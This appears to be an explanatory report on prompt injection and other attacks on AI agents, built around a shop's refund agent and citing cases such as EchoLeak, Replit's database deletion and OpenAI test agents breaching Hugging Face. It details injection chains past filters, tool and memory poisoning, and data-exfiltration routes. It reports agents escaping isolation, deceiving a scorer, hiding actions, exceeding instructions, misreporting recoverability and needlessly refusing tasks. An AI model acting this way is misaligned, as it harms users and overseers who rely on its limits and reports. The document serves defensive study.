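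The shop's payment system would reject a refund request from the fraudster because he has no account with it, but the agent does. If his email persuades the agent to request a refund, the payment system receives a valid request from an authorised user. This attack doesn't require a software bug. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* compares the result to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs his own program on someone else's machine. The comparison suits an agent that can run any command better than one whose only tool pays small refunds under fixed rules.

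Permissions that are harmless individually can also enable an attack when combined. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, cite the example of listing the files in a folder, encrypting them and deleting the originals. Each is a routine administrative task, so a check that looks at one action at a time could approve all three, even though together they amount to a ransomware attack.

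### Counting the paths

Suppose the agent reads five kinds of untrusted input: emails, attachments, order notes, product reviews and courier pages. It also has four tools that can change something: they send mail, pay refunds, edit orders and delete messages. Any of the inputs could carry an instruction to use any of these tools, so there are 5 × 4 = 20 possible paths. If the shop adds a tool for cancelling deliveries, each input could trigger that too, which adds five paths for a total of 25.

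The count shows how many combinations the shop needs to check, but not how many attacks would work. It gives equal weight to a path from an email to a refund and a path from a product review to an edited order. It also leaves out attacks that use several tools in a row and tools that only read, which matter a great deal in data theft. Even so, it shows why a tool that nobody needs is worth removing. Removing the tool that deletes messages would close five paths.

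### Tools that carry instructions

Rescorla notes that developers can add a tool without adapting the model, because the tool comes with its own documentation. Tool poisoning exploits this with a malicious description, which reaches the model before it has chosen any tool.

The courier plug-in's description might contain an instruction for the agent to include the customer's phone number in every parcel query. The tracking would still work, so the clerk would have no reason to suspect anything. The description could also contain an instruction to copy all outgoing mail to another address, which the agent might follow even if it never used the plug-in.

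The shop could read each description before installing a tool and have its software reject later changes until someone approves them. That would protect against descriptions that turn malicious after approval, but not against malicious code inside the tool or malicious text in its results.

### Instructions that stay in memory

Poisoned memory can cause harm weeks after the attack. An email in March might get an agent to save a note saying that a certain customer's refunds need no approval. The agent could act on that note in April, when the email is no longer part of its input and a filter on incoming mail can't catch the attack.

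*Bad Memory* (2026) tested agents with malicious instructions in the files they load as memory. One file contained a planted rule to recommend a particular credit card whenever the user asked about finance. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the rule as a probable injection and refused to follow it. But it left the user to decide whether to delete the rule, so the rule remained in later sessions. In another case, GPT-5.2 moved the malicious text to a different file.

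A test that records only whether the agent obeyed would count the credit card case as a successful defence. The shop would still have a poisoned file, which a weaker model might obey later. Having the agent delete such rules automatically is also risky, because it might mistake one of the shop's real rules for an attack.

### When agents pass work to each other

An agent that delegates a task often passes on its conclusion without the source. If one agent tells a refund agent that a manager has approved £400, the refund agent can't see that the claim came from a customer's email. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* describes the same problem with tool inputs. One agent prepares them from untrusted data, and another runs the tool without the context needed to check them.

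Human approval is also harder in a system with several agents. The approval screen may show only the first agent's planned action, while other agents call a payment service, change financial records and send notifications. A button labelled "Update customer record" may hide a direct change to the live database. Five agents can also send five approval requests where one would have been enough, and a busy clerk may start approving them without reading them.

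An instruction can spread further if it tells each agent to repeat it in its own messages, much as a computer worm copies itself from machine to machine. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* cites 2024 research on such worms. The evidence for spread between agents is weaker than the evidence for attacks on a single agent. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* lists threats compiled with the help of generative AI and an expert reviewer, but reports no experiments on them.

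### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns that an attacker can use an agent to steal data when the agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. A mailbox can provide all three, because it holds private messages, anyone can write to it, and the agent can reply.

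Users often create the combination without noticing. Willison partly blames MCP because it encourages people to mix tools from different sources. He also gives an example where a single MCP server was enough. GitHub's server could read public reports that anyone can file, read private code repositories and publish proposed changes containing the private material.

Taking away any one of the three abilities would stop the theft, but the shop needs its agent to see orders, read customers' letters and answer them. The ability to communicate is probably the easiest to narrow. The shop could let the agent write only to addresses on orders. This would not stop the fraudster if he had bought something himself, so the software would also have to check that each reply contained only the recipient's own details.

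The rule covers only data theft, so it misses some attacks on agents. The fraudster who gets a £400 refund needs only untrusted content and one powerful tool, with no private data or outgoing message.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented example of Willison's combination is EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's Copilot that OWASP cites for Goal Hijack. Researchers at the company Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack as a chain in which each step got past a separate safeguard:

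1. The attacker emailed an employee. The hidden instruction read like an ordinary request to a person, so Microsoft's injection detector missed it.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work, and the system retrieved the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot followed the instruction and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. A filter that should have removed outside links did not recognise the format.
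4. The employee's software tried to load the image automatically. It would have blocked an unknown website, but the request went through an approved Microsoft service, which passed the details on to the attacker.

Copilot could communicate with an outsider by displaying a picture. A check of its tools might have missed this because Copilot could not send email by itself.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft knew of no exploitation against customers. It also reports that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 (high).

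Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production AI system, though the theft took place in a researchers' demonstration. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier, similar flaw in the same product, Copilot, found in February 2024 and fixed by Microsoft that July. A phishing email made Copilot collect sensitive information from the inbox and place it in a link. Unlike EchoLeak, this attack required the user to click the link.

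A related demonstration, ShadowLeak, attacked ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to a user's Gmail. A hidden instruction in an email told the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request came from the provider's servers, so the victim's own browser and security software might have no record of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and this case too provides no evidence of real victims.

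### Rating the risk of one system

Companies need to work out which listed threats matter in their own systems, and *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for doing so. Analysts first map the system's data, tools and connections. They then ask the owner how bad it would be to lose the confidentiality, integrity or availability of each asset. For each serious outcome, they draw an attack tree, which breaks the outcome down into what an attacker must achieve and the possible routes to achieving it. Finally, they rate the likelihood of each route and combine it with the impact.

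Their case study is close to the shop's. A developer runs an online booking service and uses OpenClaw, the open-source agent, to answer customers' emails and query the customer database. A malicious customer wants other customers' records. He has to take control of the agent and get the data out, and both steps must succeed. Within each step, he will choose the easiest route. The likelihood is therefore:

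likelihood = min(easiest way to take control, easiest way to get data out)

Low, moderate and high are scored as 1, 2 and 3. Both steps score 3 in OpenClaw's default configuration. The impact is also 3 because the records are personal data, so the risk is 3 × 3 = 9, or "very high".

The developer could run the agent's commands in a sandbox with no network connection, which blocks one way of sending data out. But the agent could still send data through its email tool, which runs outside the sandbox, or put the data in the address of an image that the developer's chat program loads automatically, as in EchoLeak. The easiest remaining way to send data out still scores 3, and the risk stays at 9.

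The risk falls only when the developer closes the remaining routes by limiting whom the agent may email and removing suspicious web addresses from its replies. The way out then scores 1, so the risk is 1 × 3 = 3, or "moderate". Taking control of the agent remains as easy as before, because its job is to read customers' emails.

| Harm | Default risk | Added control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
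| A customer steals other customers' records | 9 | Sandbox without a network connection | 9 |
| A customer steals other customers' records | 9 | Approved recipients and cleaned replies as well | 3 |
| A competitor makes the agent overload the database | 9 | Limits on database queries | 3 |
| The agent corrupts booking records by mistake | 6 | Read-only access to the database | 3 |

The last case involves no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent leaves out the payment condition, so it also cancels paid bookings and triggers mistaken refunds.

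The ratings are expert judgements, not measurements, so a fall from 9 to 3 does not mean that the danger has fallen by two-thirds. The score also stays the same when a defender closes one of several equally easy routes, even though the attacker then has fewer options. Van hamme and colleagues therefore recommend looking at all the open routes as well as the easiest one. They have applied the method only to a single agent, so it remains untested on systems where agents delegate to one another.

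### How often do attacks succeed?

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models from 2025. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded. An attempt usually counted as a success only if the agent carried out a harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that called tools were the most vulnerable, at 4.82%, compared with 2.51% for coding agents.

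Although few individual attempts succeeded, participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. The 44 attacks that worked on it were unusually effective on the other models, with success rates of 44% to 81% on each. Real attackers would probably do worse in a single attempt, because participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger.

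Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that old attacks from the competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. These rates don't measure how well the models resist new attacks written specifically for each of them.

Two other studies compare fixed attacks with ones that an attacking system revises after each failure. *SIR* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as browser agents on 1,024 tasks, mostly with injections found on real web pages, and allowed up to 64 attempts at each task. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which the attack succeeded.

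| Study | Model | Fixed attack | Revised attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SIR* | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 54 |
| *SIR* | Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 | 24 |
| *SIR* | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 28 |
| *BrowseSafe++* | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1 | 30.7 |
| *BrowseSafe++* | GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 65.2 |
| *BrowseSafe++* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9 | 92.9 |
| *BrowseSafe++* | Kimi K2 | 0.6 | 95.4 |

The two studies used different tasks, so their rates cannot be compared. Within each study, the fixed attacks made every model look far safer than it was. They also hid large differences between models, since GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 were almost equal until the attacker began to adapt.

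In *BrowseSafe++*, revised attacks succeeded more often when they only had to change the model's answer than when they had to make the model change something else, such as a file or a message. The success rates were 40.6% and 7.9% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 5, and 81.4% and 28.5% for GPT-5.5.

Kurakin and colleagues used a stronger attacker, a group of 16 agents that shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. With Gemini 4 Argon as both attacker and defender, the attacker succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% within 320. Gemini 4 Argon also defeated the open models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 99% of scenarios. Three weaker Gemini models never defeated Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts, so tests using only those attackers would have missed its vulnerability.

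These figures describe the models more than the products built on them, because Google's additional defences were switched off. Kurakin and colleagues also chose harmless target actions unrelated to the task, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor. This let them test whether a model obeys the right person separately from whether it recognises danger. A model might have refused some of these instructions if the actions had been harmful. In a smaller test with harmful goals and Google's defences switched on, their method succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

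### What a 1% success rate means

The calculation for a persistent attacker in the competition also applies to the shop. If each malicious email has a 1% chance of taking control of its agent, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%

Only malicious emails count as exposures here, so a shop that receives 100 ordinary letters has not run this risk.

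Independence is a strong assumption. If the fraudster sends the same email 100 times and the model always treats it the same way, he succeeds every time or never, and his overall chance stays at 1%. If he learns from each failure, his chance rises with each attempt.

The results in *BrowseSafe++* differ from the formula's predictions in both directions. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the original injections worked on 2.05% of tasks. At that rate, 64 independent attempts would succeed at least once on about 73% of tasks, but the actual figure was 31%, probably because almost every version of the attack failed on some tasks. Against GPT-5.5, the original rate of 0.49% predicts success on about 27% of tasks, but the attacker reached 65% by adapting.

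Failures can also coincide across models. The revised attacks succeeded against all seven models on 284 tasks, or 28%. If the models' weaknesses were unrelated, the expected share would be about 12%, the product of the seven attack success rates. Of the roughly 314 tasks on which Claude Sonnet 5 failed, the other six models also failed on about 90%. Using a second model to check the first would therefore give less protection than multiplying their error rates suggests.

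### What limits achieve and what they cost

No model resists every injection, so Rescorla advises developers to assume the model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do. The shop's checks on refunds are an example of such a limit.

Another approach is to separate data from control, so that untrusted text can't determine what the agent does next. Kurakin and colleagues name two designs based on system security, CaMeL and FIDES, and Van hamme and colleagues cite the same work as an example of splitting the job between a planning model and an executing one. In the lamp case, the planning model might see only the clerk's request and the shop's rules. It would plan to find the order, check whether the lamp was broken and refund no more than the price. A second model without tools would read the customer's email and return only the order number and the damage. An instruction in the email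 to pay a stranger could not add a step to the plan.

The email could still contain a lie about the lamp. Rescorla makes a similar point about scientific papers with hidden instructions for an AI reviewer to give a favourable verdict. Limits on actions can't prevent a biased review, because the user asked for a review. This gap is serious because the attacks that only changed the answer succeeded most often in *BrowseSafe++*.

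Separation also makes the agent less flexible. If the customer wants a new lamp instead of a refund, a plan written before anyone read her email may not allow for it, and the clerk has to step in. Restricting permissions has the same drawback. The read-only database account in the OpenClaw study prevents the agent from cancelling paid bookings by mistake, but it also prevents it from cancelling the unpaid ones, which was the task. Reddy and Gujral say that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside emails away from Copilot in some situations, which may cause Copilot to miss relevant information.

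A model's own caution can reduce task completion even more. *Conartist* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed only 41.67% of its tasks in tests with computer-use agents, and none under some openly malicious attacks. An attacker who only wanted to stop the shop from answering its customers could exploit this by making his instructions easy to spot. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks compromised Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 8.4% of runs, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6%. *INFUSE* also warns against reading too much into Claude Sonnet 4.6's 3.2% compromise rate, because a spending limit cut its runs short.

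Filters also interrupt legitimate work. In *BrowseSafe++*, GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of harmless pages when asked to look for injections. A small detector that the researchers trained for this task wrongly flagged between 1.35% and 7.40% of them, depending on the page format. Several of the researchers work for Perplexity, which has its own browser agent, so an independent test would be useful. Recognising an attack did not guarantee that a model would resist it either. In about 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had identified it as an attack in a separate test.

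## Where do the taxonomies put damage to other systems?

Most taxonomy entries name a method or a weakness, whereas damage is an outcome. Suppose the shop loses its order database. The fraudster may have emailed the agent an instruction to delete it, a malicious plug-in may have deleted it, or the agent may have misunderstood a request to tidy up. A taxonomy might put these events under three different entries and have none for the loss itself, just as NSFOCUS's matrix has none for the loss of the complaints folder.

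### Four entries that involve damage

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) comes closest to classifying by outcome, because its Impact tactic covers harm. Under this tactic, the attacker aims to "manipulate, interrupt, erode confidence in, or destroy your AI systems and data". One Impact technique is *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, in which an attacker destroys data through an agent's tool to make systems or services unavailable. This technique combines an outcome with a method, so a lost database belongs there only if an attacker used an agent to destroy it.

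The table compares this technique with the three entries in OWASP's agentic list that come closest to damage.

| Entry | What it identifies | When it would cover the shop's lost database |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS: Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | An outcome, a method and an attacker | The fraudster gets the agent to delete it |
| OWASP: Unexpected Code Execution | A method | The agent runs an unsafe script that deletes it |
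| OWASP: Cascading Failures | How harm spreads | One agent wrongly reports that the orders are duplicates, and another deletes them |
| OWASP: Rogue Agents | The agent's condition | The agent departs from its purpose and deletes it while appearing to work normally |

The categories Unexpected Code Execution and Rogue Agents can apply even when nothing has been damaged. For example, an unexpected script might only print a line of text. A count of incidents in these categories therefore wouldn't show how many systems were damaged.

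Analysts can also have trouble choosing the right category under Impact. Under *Impact (AML.TA0011)*, OpenClaw's threat model classifies an attacker running commands on the user's computer as the ATLAS technique "Erode AI Model Integrity". The harm is to the computer, and the model may be working exactly as before. Anyone searching the threat model for damage to ordinary machines could easily miss the entry.

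An online copy of the ATLAS entry, insidejob's *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, labels the technique "realized". The label indicates that the technique has been used in practice, but it doesn't show how much data anyone lost.

### An attacker turns an agent against its host

In July 2025, an outsider added a prompt to the public source code of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. The prompt instructed the agent to wipe the user's files and delete resources in the user's cloud account. Amazon then distributed the prompt to users in version 1.84 of the assistant's extension for Visual Studio Code, a code editor. The extension had nearly a million installations.

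Amazon withdrew the version about a week after releasing it. The malicious code had reached many computers but apparently destroyed nothing. Amazon said that a syntax error had stopped the code from working and that no customer had lost anything. The attacker claimed to have made it defective on purpose, to expose Amazon's poor security.

This case fits ATLAS's definition of data destruction well, except that no damage occurred. An attacker tried to use the agent's own tools against the computer it was running on. OWASP cites the case under Tool Misuse, but it would also fit Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities because the attacker's prompt arrived in an official update.

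### An agent deletes a live database

The same month, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using Replit's coding agent to build an application. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. He had told it to make no further changes without his permission. The agent then told him he couldn't restore the data, but he did.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate development databases from live ones. That change would limit the damage from an attack as well as from a mistake.

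The cause of the incident is less clear than the events themselves. Much of the public evidence comes from Lemkin's posts and from the agent's explanations, including a statement that it had "panicked". The agent's explanations are weak evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for an action without any reliable record of what caused it. Nobody has suggested that an attacker was involved.

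OWASP cites the deletion as an example of Rogue Agents. The agent did depart from its instructions, but a bad choice of command and excessive permissions would explain the loss equally well, so the evidence doesn't show that the agent had rogue aims.

### Test agents break into Hugging Face

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets, was much larger. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure — July 2026* (2026). It could tell that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the intrusion, but not which model they used. On 21 July, OpenAI publicly identified its own agents as the source.

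OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives the most detailed account of the damage. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet. The agents reached the internet on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems.

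The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They obtained administrator access to one group of connected machines and copied private test files, including a 731 MB file from a user's account. They also altered a private code repository, but the change never reached released software.

Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He said every destructive command it sent to the cloud services was a dry run, which simulates a command without making any changes. Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines and replace credentials.

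OpenAI's own research environment suffered a clearer loss of service. Late on 4 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, an internal server for software packages became unavailable. OpenAI attributes the outage to the volume of activity by agents, not to an attempt to shut the server down, although the agents had earlier gained administrator access to it.

OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

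Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to generate the answers the automatic scorer expected. But they believed the scorer would also check how they got the answers, so they looked for ways to deceive it. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never put that check in place.

The investigators disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that the goal was to steal the test solutions. METR thinks the main goal was to find out how the scorer worked. METR's explanation is probably better founded, because its investigators could read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions.

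METR's evidence also has gaps. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, although METR says that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was lost. METR did not check OpenAI's technical report, so the damage figures still depend on the two companies involved.

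California sued OpenAI over the breach on 16 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the state alleges at least 80 incidents, which were not necessarily all successful attacks. No court has tested the allegations. The article also reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently linked to cybersecurity tests.

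Other companies' agents have harmed outside systems during tests. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 that published a malicious software package on a public site. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One of those systems exposed credentials, which the agent used to enter a security company's systems.

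### Why "adversaries may" does not fit

MITRE writes its definitions around an attacker. Every ATLAS tactic begins with "The adversary is", and the data-destruction technique begins with "Adversaries may". This wording fits the Amazon Q incident but not the Replit one, where Lemkin was the legitimate user and the agent was working for him. To record the deletion as data destruction, an analyst would have to treat the agent as an adversary or ignore part of the definition. If the analyst left it out, a list of destructive incidents would omit a real loss of data.

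The Hugging Face breach is harder to classify because the victim did face something like an attacker. Its staff described stolen credentials and movement between systems before they knew that a test had caused the intrusion. Their description was still accurate after they found out, and the defences against such actions are much the same for a criminal as for a test agent.

The definitions don't fit OpenAI's side of the incident. The company had given its agents a task, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. According to METR, agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned work. Treating the agents as the adversary would describe their behaviour but hide OpenAI's responsibility for running and containing them.

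Data destruction would be the wrong technique for classifying what happened to Hugging Face, since the main known harm was unauthorised access and copying. ATLAS has other entries for stealing data and credentials, so an analyst who looked only under Impact would miss most of what happened to the company.

Under the US practices published in October 2026, the Hugging Face breach would probably count as a control incident, which can happen without an adversary. But the practices cover only training and evaluation, so they have no category for Replit's agent, which a customer was using for real work.

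Classifying by harm avoids the question of who caused it. *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), classifies the breach as direct harm to property and organisational assets. The entry dates from 20 July, the day before OpenAI's announcement. Its classification could stay the same after the announcement, but one that assumed an outside attacker would have needed correction.

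A company needs more than a record of harm to prevent another breach. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log agents' misbehaviour and investigate what led to the most serious cases, including how the agents' motives arose from training and the conditions of use. In the Hugging Face case, the investigation would have to explain both the impossible tasks and the weak isolation.

### Does Microsoft's taxonomy solve the problem?

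Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems* (2025), by the company's AI red team, includes failures that happen without an attacker. It divides failures into security failures, which lead to a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the agent system, and safety failures, which affect the responsible use of AI and often harm users or society. It also separates failures that are new to agents from those already found in other AI systems.

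Microsoft's taxonomy includes memory poisoning and incorrect permissions among its security failures. Its safety failures include misinterpreting instructions and pursuing a goal at the expense of users' safety. An analyst can therefore use it to classify harm that an agent causes on its own, which ATLAS's definitions don't cover.

The three cases show how far the division helps.

| Case | Reason to call it a security failure | Reason to call it a safety failure |
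|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | An attacker changed the agent's instructions | None is needed to explain the attempt |
| Replit | The agent had permission to delete live data | The agent acted against the user's instructions and harmed him |
| Hugging Face | The agents escaped isolation and obtained private data | The agents pursued a test result in ways their developer did not intend |

Only the Amazon Q case clearly belongs in one group. In the Replit case, "safety failure" describes the agent's conduct, but the result was lost availability, which is a standard security concern. The deleted database was also part of the user's application, while Microsoft's definition of security refers to the agent system.

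OpenAI had the same difficulty with its own incident. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the breach was a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) as much as of security. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", but the agents also exploited real weaknesses in OpenAI's systems.

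It is therefore better to let both labels apply to the same incident than to sort each incident under one. The labels matter in practice because different teams often handle the two subjects. If only OpenAI's security staff dealt with the breach, they might improve the isolation without changing the training that rewarded persistence. Alignment researchers working alone might leave the vulnerable server in place for the next model.

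Neither label shows whose system was damaged. Hugging Face's machines were outside OpenAI's agent system, so an analyst would need to add the victim and the harm separately. A usable record could list the cause as uninstructed action during testing, the weakness as poor isolation and the harm as private data taken from another company. Microsoft's taxonomy has terms for the cause and the weakness, but its main division has none for the harm.

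### AI as the attacker's instrument

Criminals can also use AI to damage systems that contain no AI. For these attacks, ATT&CK, MITRE's matrix for ordinary computer networks, is usually a better guide than ATLAS, because a program that wipes disks works the same way whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized each account's activity and matched the actions to techniques in version 18 of the ATT&CK matrix. The resulting 13,873 observations covered all 14 tactics.

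Most of the accounts used the model for preparation. About 69% used it to develop capabilities, usually malware, and 64.7% used it to disguise files or information. The Impact tactic made up 2.8% of the observations, or about 390. Lateral movement, in which an attacker spreads from one system to another, made up 0.7%.

These figures measure what people asked Claude to help with, not the damage those people caused. A criminal who used Claude to write malware could have deployed it later without help, and Anthropic might never have learned of the victim. Guru and colleagues also chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the 832 are not a representative sample of attackers, or even of the accounts Anthropic banned.

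Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. They did not multiply the parts, because someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would score zero. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise.

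The highest score went to a group that had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for espionage. The group used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, but in this case the agent carried out many stages of the attack itself and decided what to do next. ATT&CK has identifiers for the individual actions, but Guru and colleagues point out that version 18 had none for this kind of autonomous coordination.

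Anthropic proposes a new set of categories that cut across the matrix and describe how AI connects the steps of an attack. This would be more useful than adding "with AI" to every existing technique, because a defender could see that an attacker had stolen passwords and, separately, that an agent had chosen which ones to steal. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how customers judge AI threats, but the gap is easy to check because, without the new categories, the attack would have the same list of techniques whether an agent or a person chose the passwords.

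MITRE added AI-related material to ATT&CK in two releases in 2026. Version 19, published on 28 April, included the techniques "Generate Content" and "Query Public AI Services", according to SCYTHE, a company that sells attack-simulation software. It also included the espionage case as a campaign. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre run by MITRE, describes operations against about 30 organisations in which attackers used Claude Code agents and MCP tools with little human involvement.

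Some of the additions cover more than AI. The version 19 text on fake audio, images and video, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense also publishes, includes material people make by hand with editing software as well as material they generate with AI. A count of attacks under that entry would therefore not measure the use of AI.

Version 20 followed on 13 October 2026. MITRE says it added "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques for company networks, along with a campaign covering an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. Between the two releases, the company-network part of ATT&CK grew from 222 to 227 techniques and from 475 to 479 sub-techniques. These are net changes for all subjects, so they don't show how many of the new entries concern AI.

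## Why does one attack fall into different categories?

Suppose the shop also has an accounts agent that reads and files suppliers' invoices. It uses a file tool, connected through MCP, that can read, save and delete the shop's records. The fraudster has been billing the shop for goods he never delivered and wants to get rid of the evidence. He emails an invoice as an image and includes an instruction, in pale text under the total, to delete last year's delivery records. The agent reads the instruction, calls the tool and deletes them.

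The shop lost its records because the model followed an instruction in an image, and because an agent that only had to file invoices could also delete records. Nobody tampered with the tool, which carried out the agent's command.

### The invoice in six taxonomies

The table gives the closest entries for three parts of the attack. The NSFOCUS row uses only the 14 risks the company added in January 2026, because its announcement does not list the older ones.

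| Taxonomy | Instruction in the image | Use of the file tool | Lost records |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFOCUS (2026) | Environment Injection Attack | Unauthorized Access to System Resources via MCP | No entry |
| ATLAS (2026.07) | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application; LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | AI Agent Tool Invocation | Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| OWASP language-model list (2026) | Prompt Injection | Excessive Agency | No entry |
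| OWASP agentic list (December 2025) | Agent Goal Hijack | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | No entry |
| NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | Indirect prompt injection, under integrity | No entry | No entry |
| Cisco (December 2025) | Image-Text Injection | Tool Exploitation | No entry |

Some of these choices are debatable. For example, the NSFOCUS entry for MCP requires unauthorised access. The shop never meant to let an outsider delete its records, but the tool received a valid request from an agent that had permission, so an analyst who looked only at the agent's permissions would not use this entry.

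More than one ATLAS label could apply to the image. MITRE describes *Prompt Infiltration* as including instructions in images, screenshots and invoices, which fits the case almost exactly. (Its OpenClaw investigation has "Prompt Smuggling" in the name instead.) *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* covers malicious content that an attacker places where an agent's tool will retrieve it, so it would also fit if the shop's software saved the invoice in a folder and the agent found it there.

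### Route, weakness, method or outcome

The labels differ mainly because they describe different aspects of the attack, so the same invoice can fit all of them. Image-Text Injection is a route into the system, Excessive Agency is a weakness in its design, AI Agent Tool Invocation is a method, and Data Destruction is an outcome. NIST's "integrity" is the property the attacker violates.

Changing one fact at a time shows what each label depends on.

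| Change to the case | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|
| The instruction is in the text of the email | Cisco's label changes to Indirect Prompt Injection, and the others stay the same |
| The agent sends the records to the fraudster instead of deleting them | ATLAS's outcome changes to exfiltration and NIST's objective to privacy. Sensitive Information Disclosure now applies in OWASP's language-model list, and Data Exfiltration via Agent Tooling in Cisco's framework |
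| The file tool can save files but not delete them | The attack fails, so Data Destruction no longer applies. Excessive Agency no longer applies either, but the labels for the injection still describe the attempt |

Only Cisco's labels would change if fraudsters switched from text to images, and NSFOCUS's labels would stay the same if they switched from destroying records to stealing them. One company could therefore report a rise in image attacks while another reported no change in data destruction, and both could be describing the same incidents correctly.

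### Different levels of detail

MCP has little to do with why the invoice attack worked, because a file tool built into the agent would have carried out the same request. Four of NSFOCUS's five MCP entries concern malicious instructions in tools, so they don't apply to the shop's tool.

They would apply if the fraudster had attacked the tool itself, for example by adding an encoded instruction to its description after the shop approved it. Under NSFOCUS's definitions, this would be tool poisoning because the description contains a malicious prompt, a hidden instruction attack because the instruction is encoded, and a "carpet-bombing scam" because the change came after approval. ATLAS has one broader technique for the change, AI Agent Tool Poisoning, which MITRE applies to both built-in tools and tools available through MCP.

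ATLAS has other entries for malicious tools, but they describe different parts of an attack. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool* covers tools as a way into the victim's supply chain, and mentions a poisoned MCP server that attackers used to steal private data. MITRE's *Poisoned AI Agent Tool* covers when the victim's agent runs the malicious tool.

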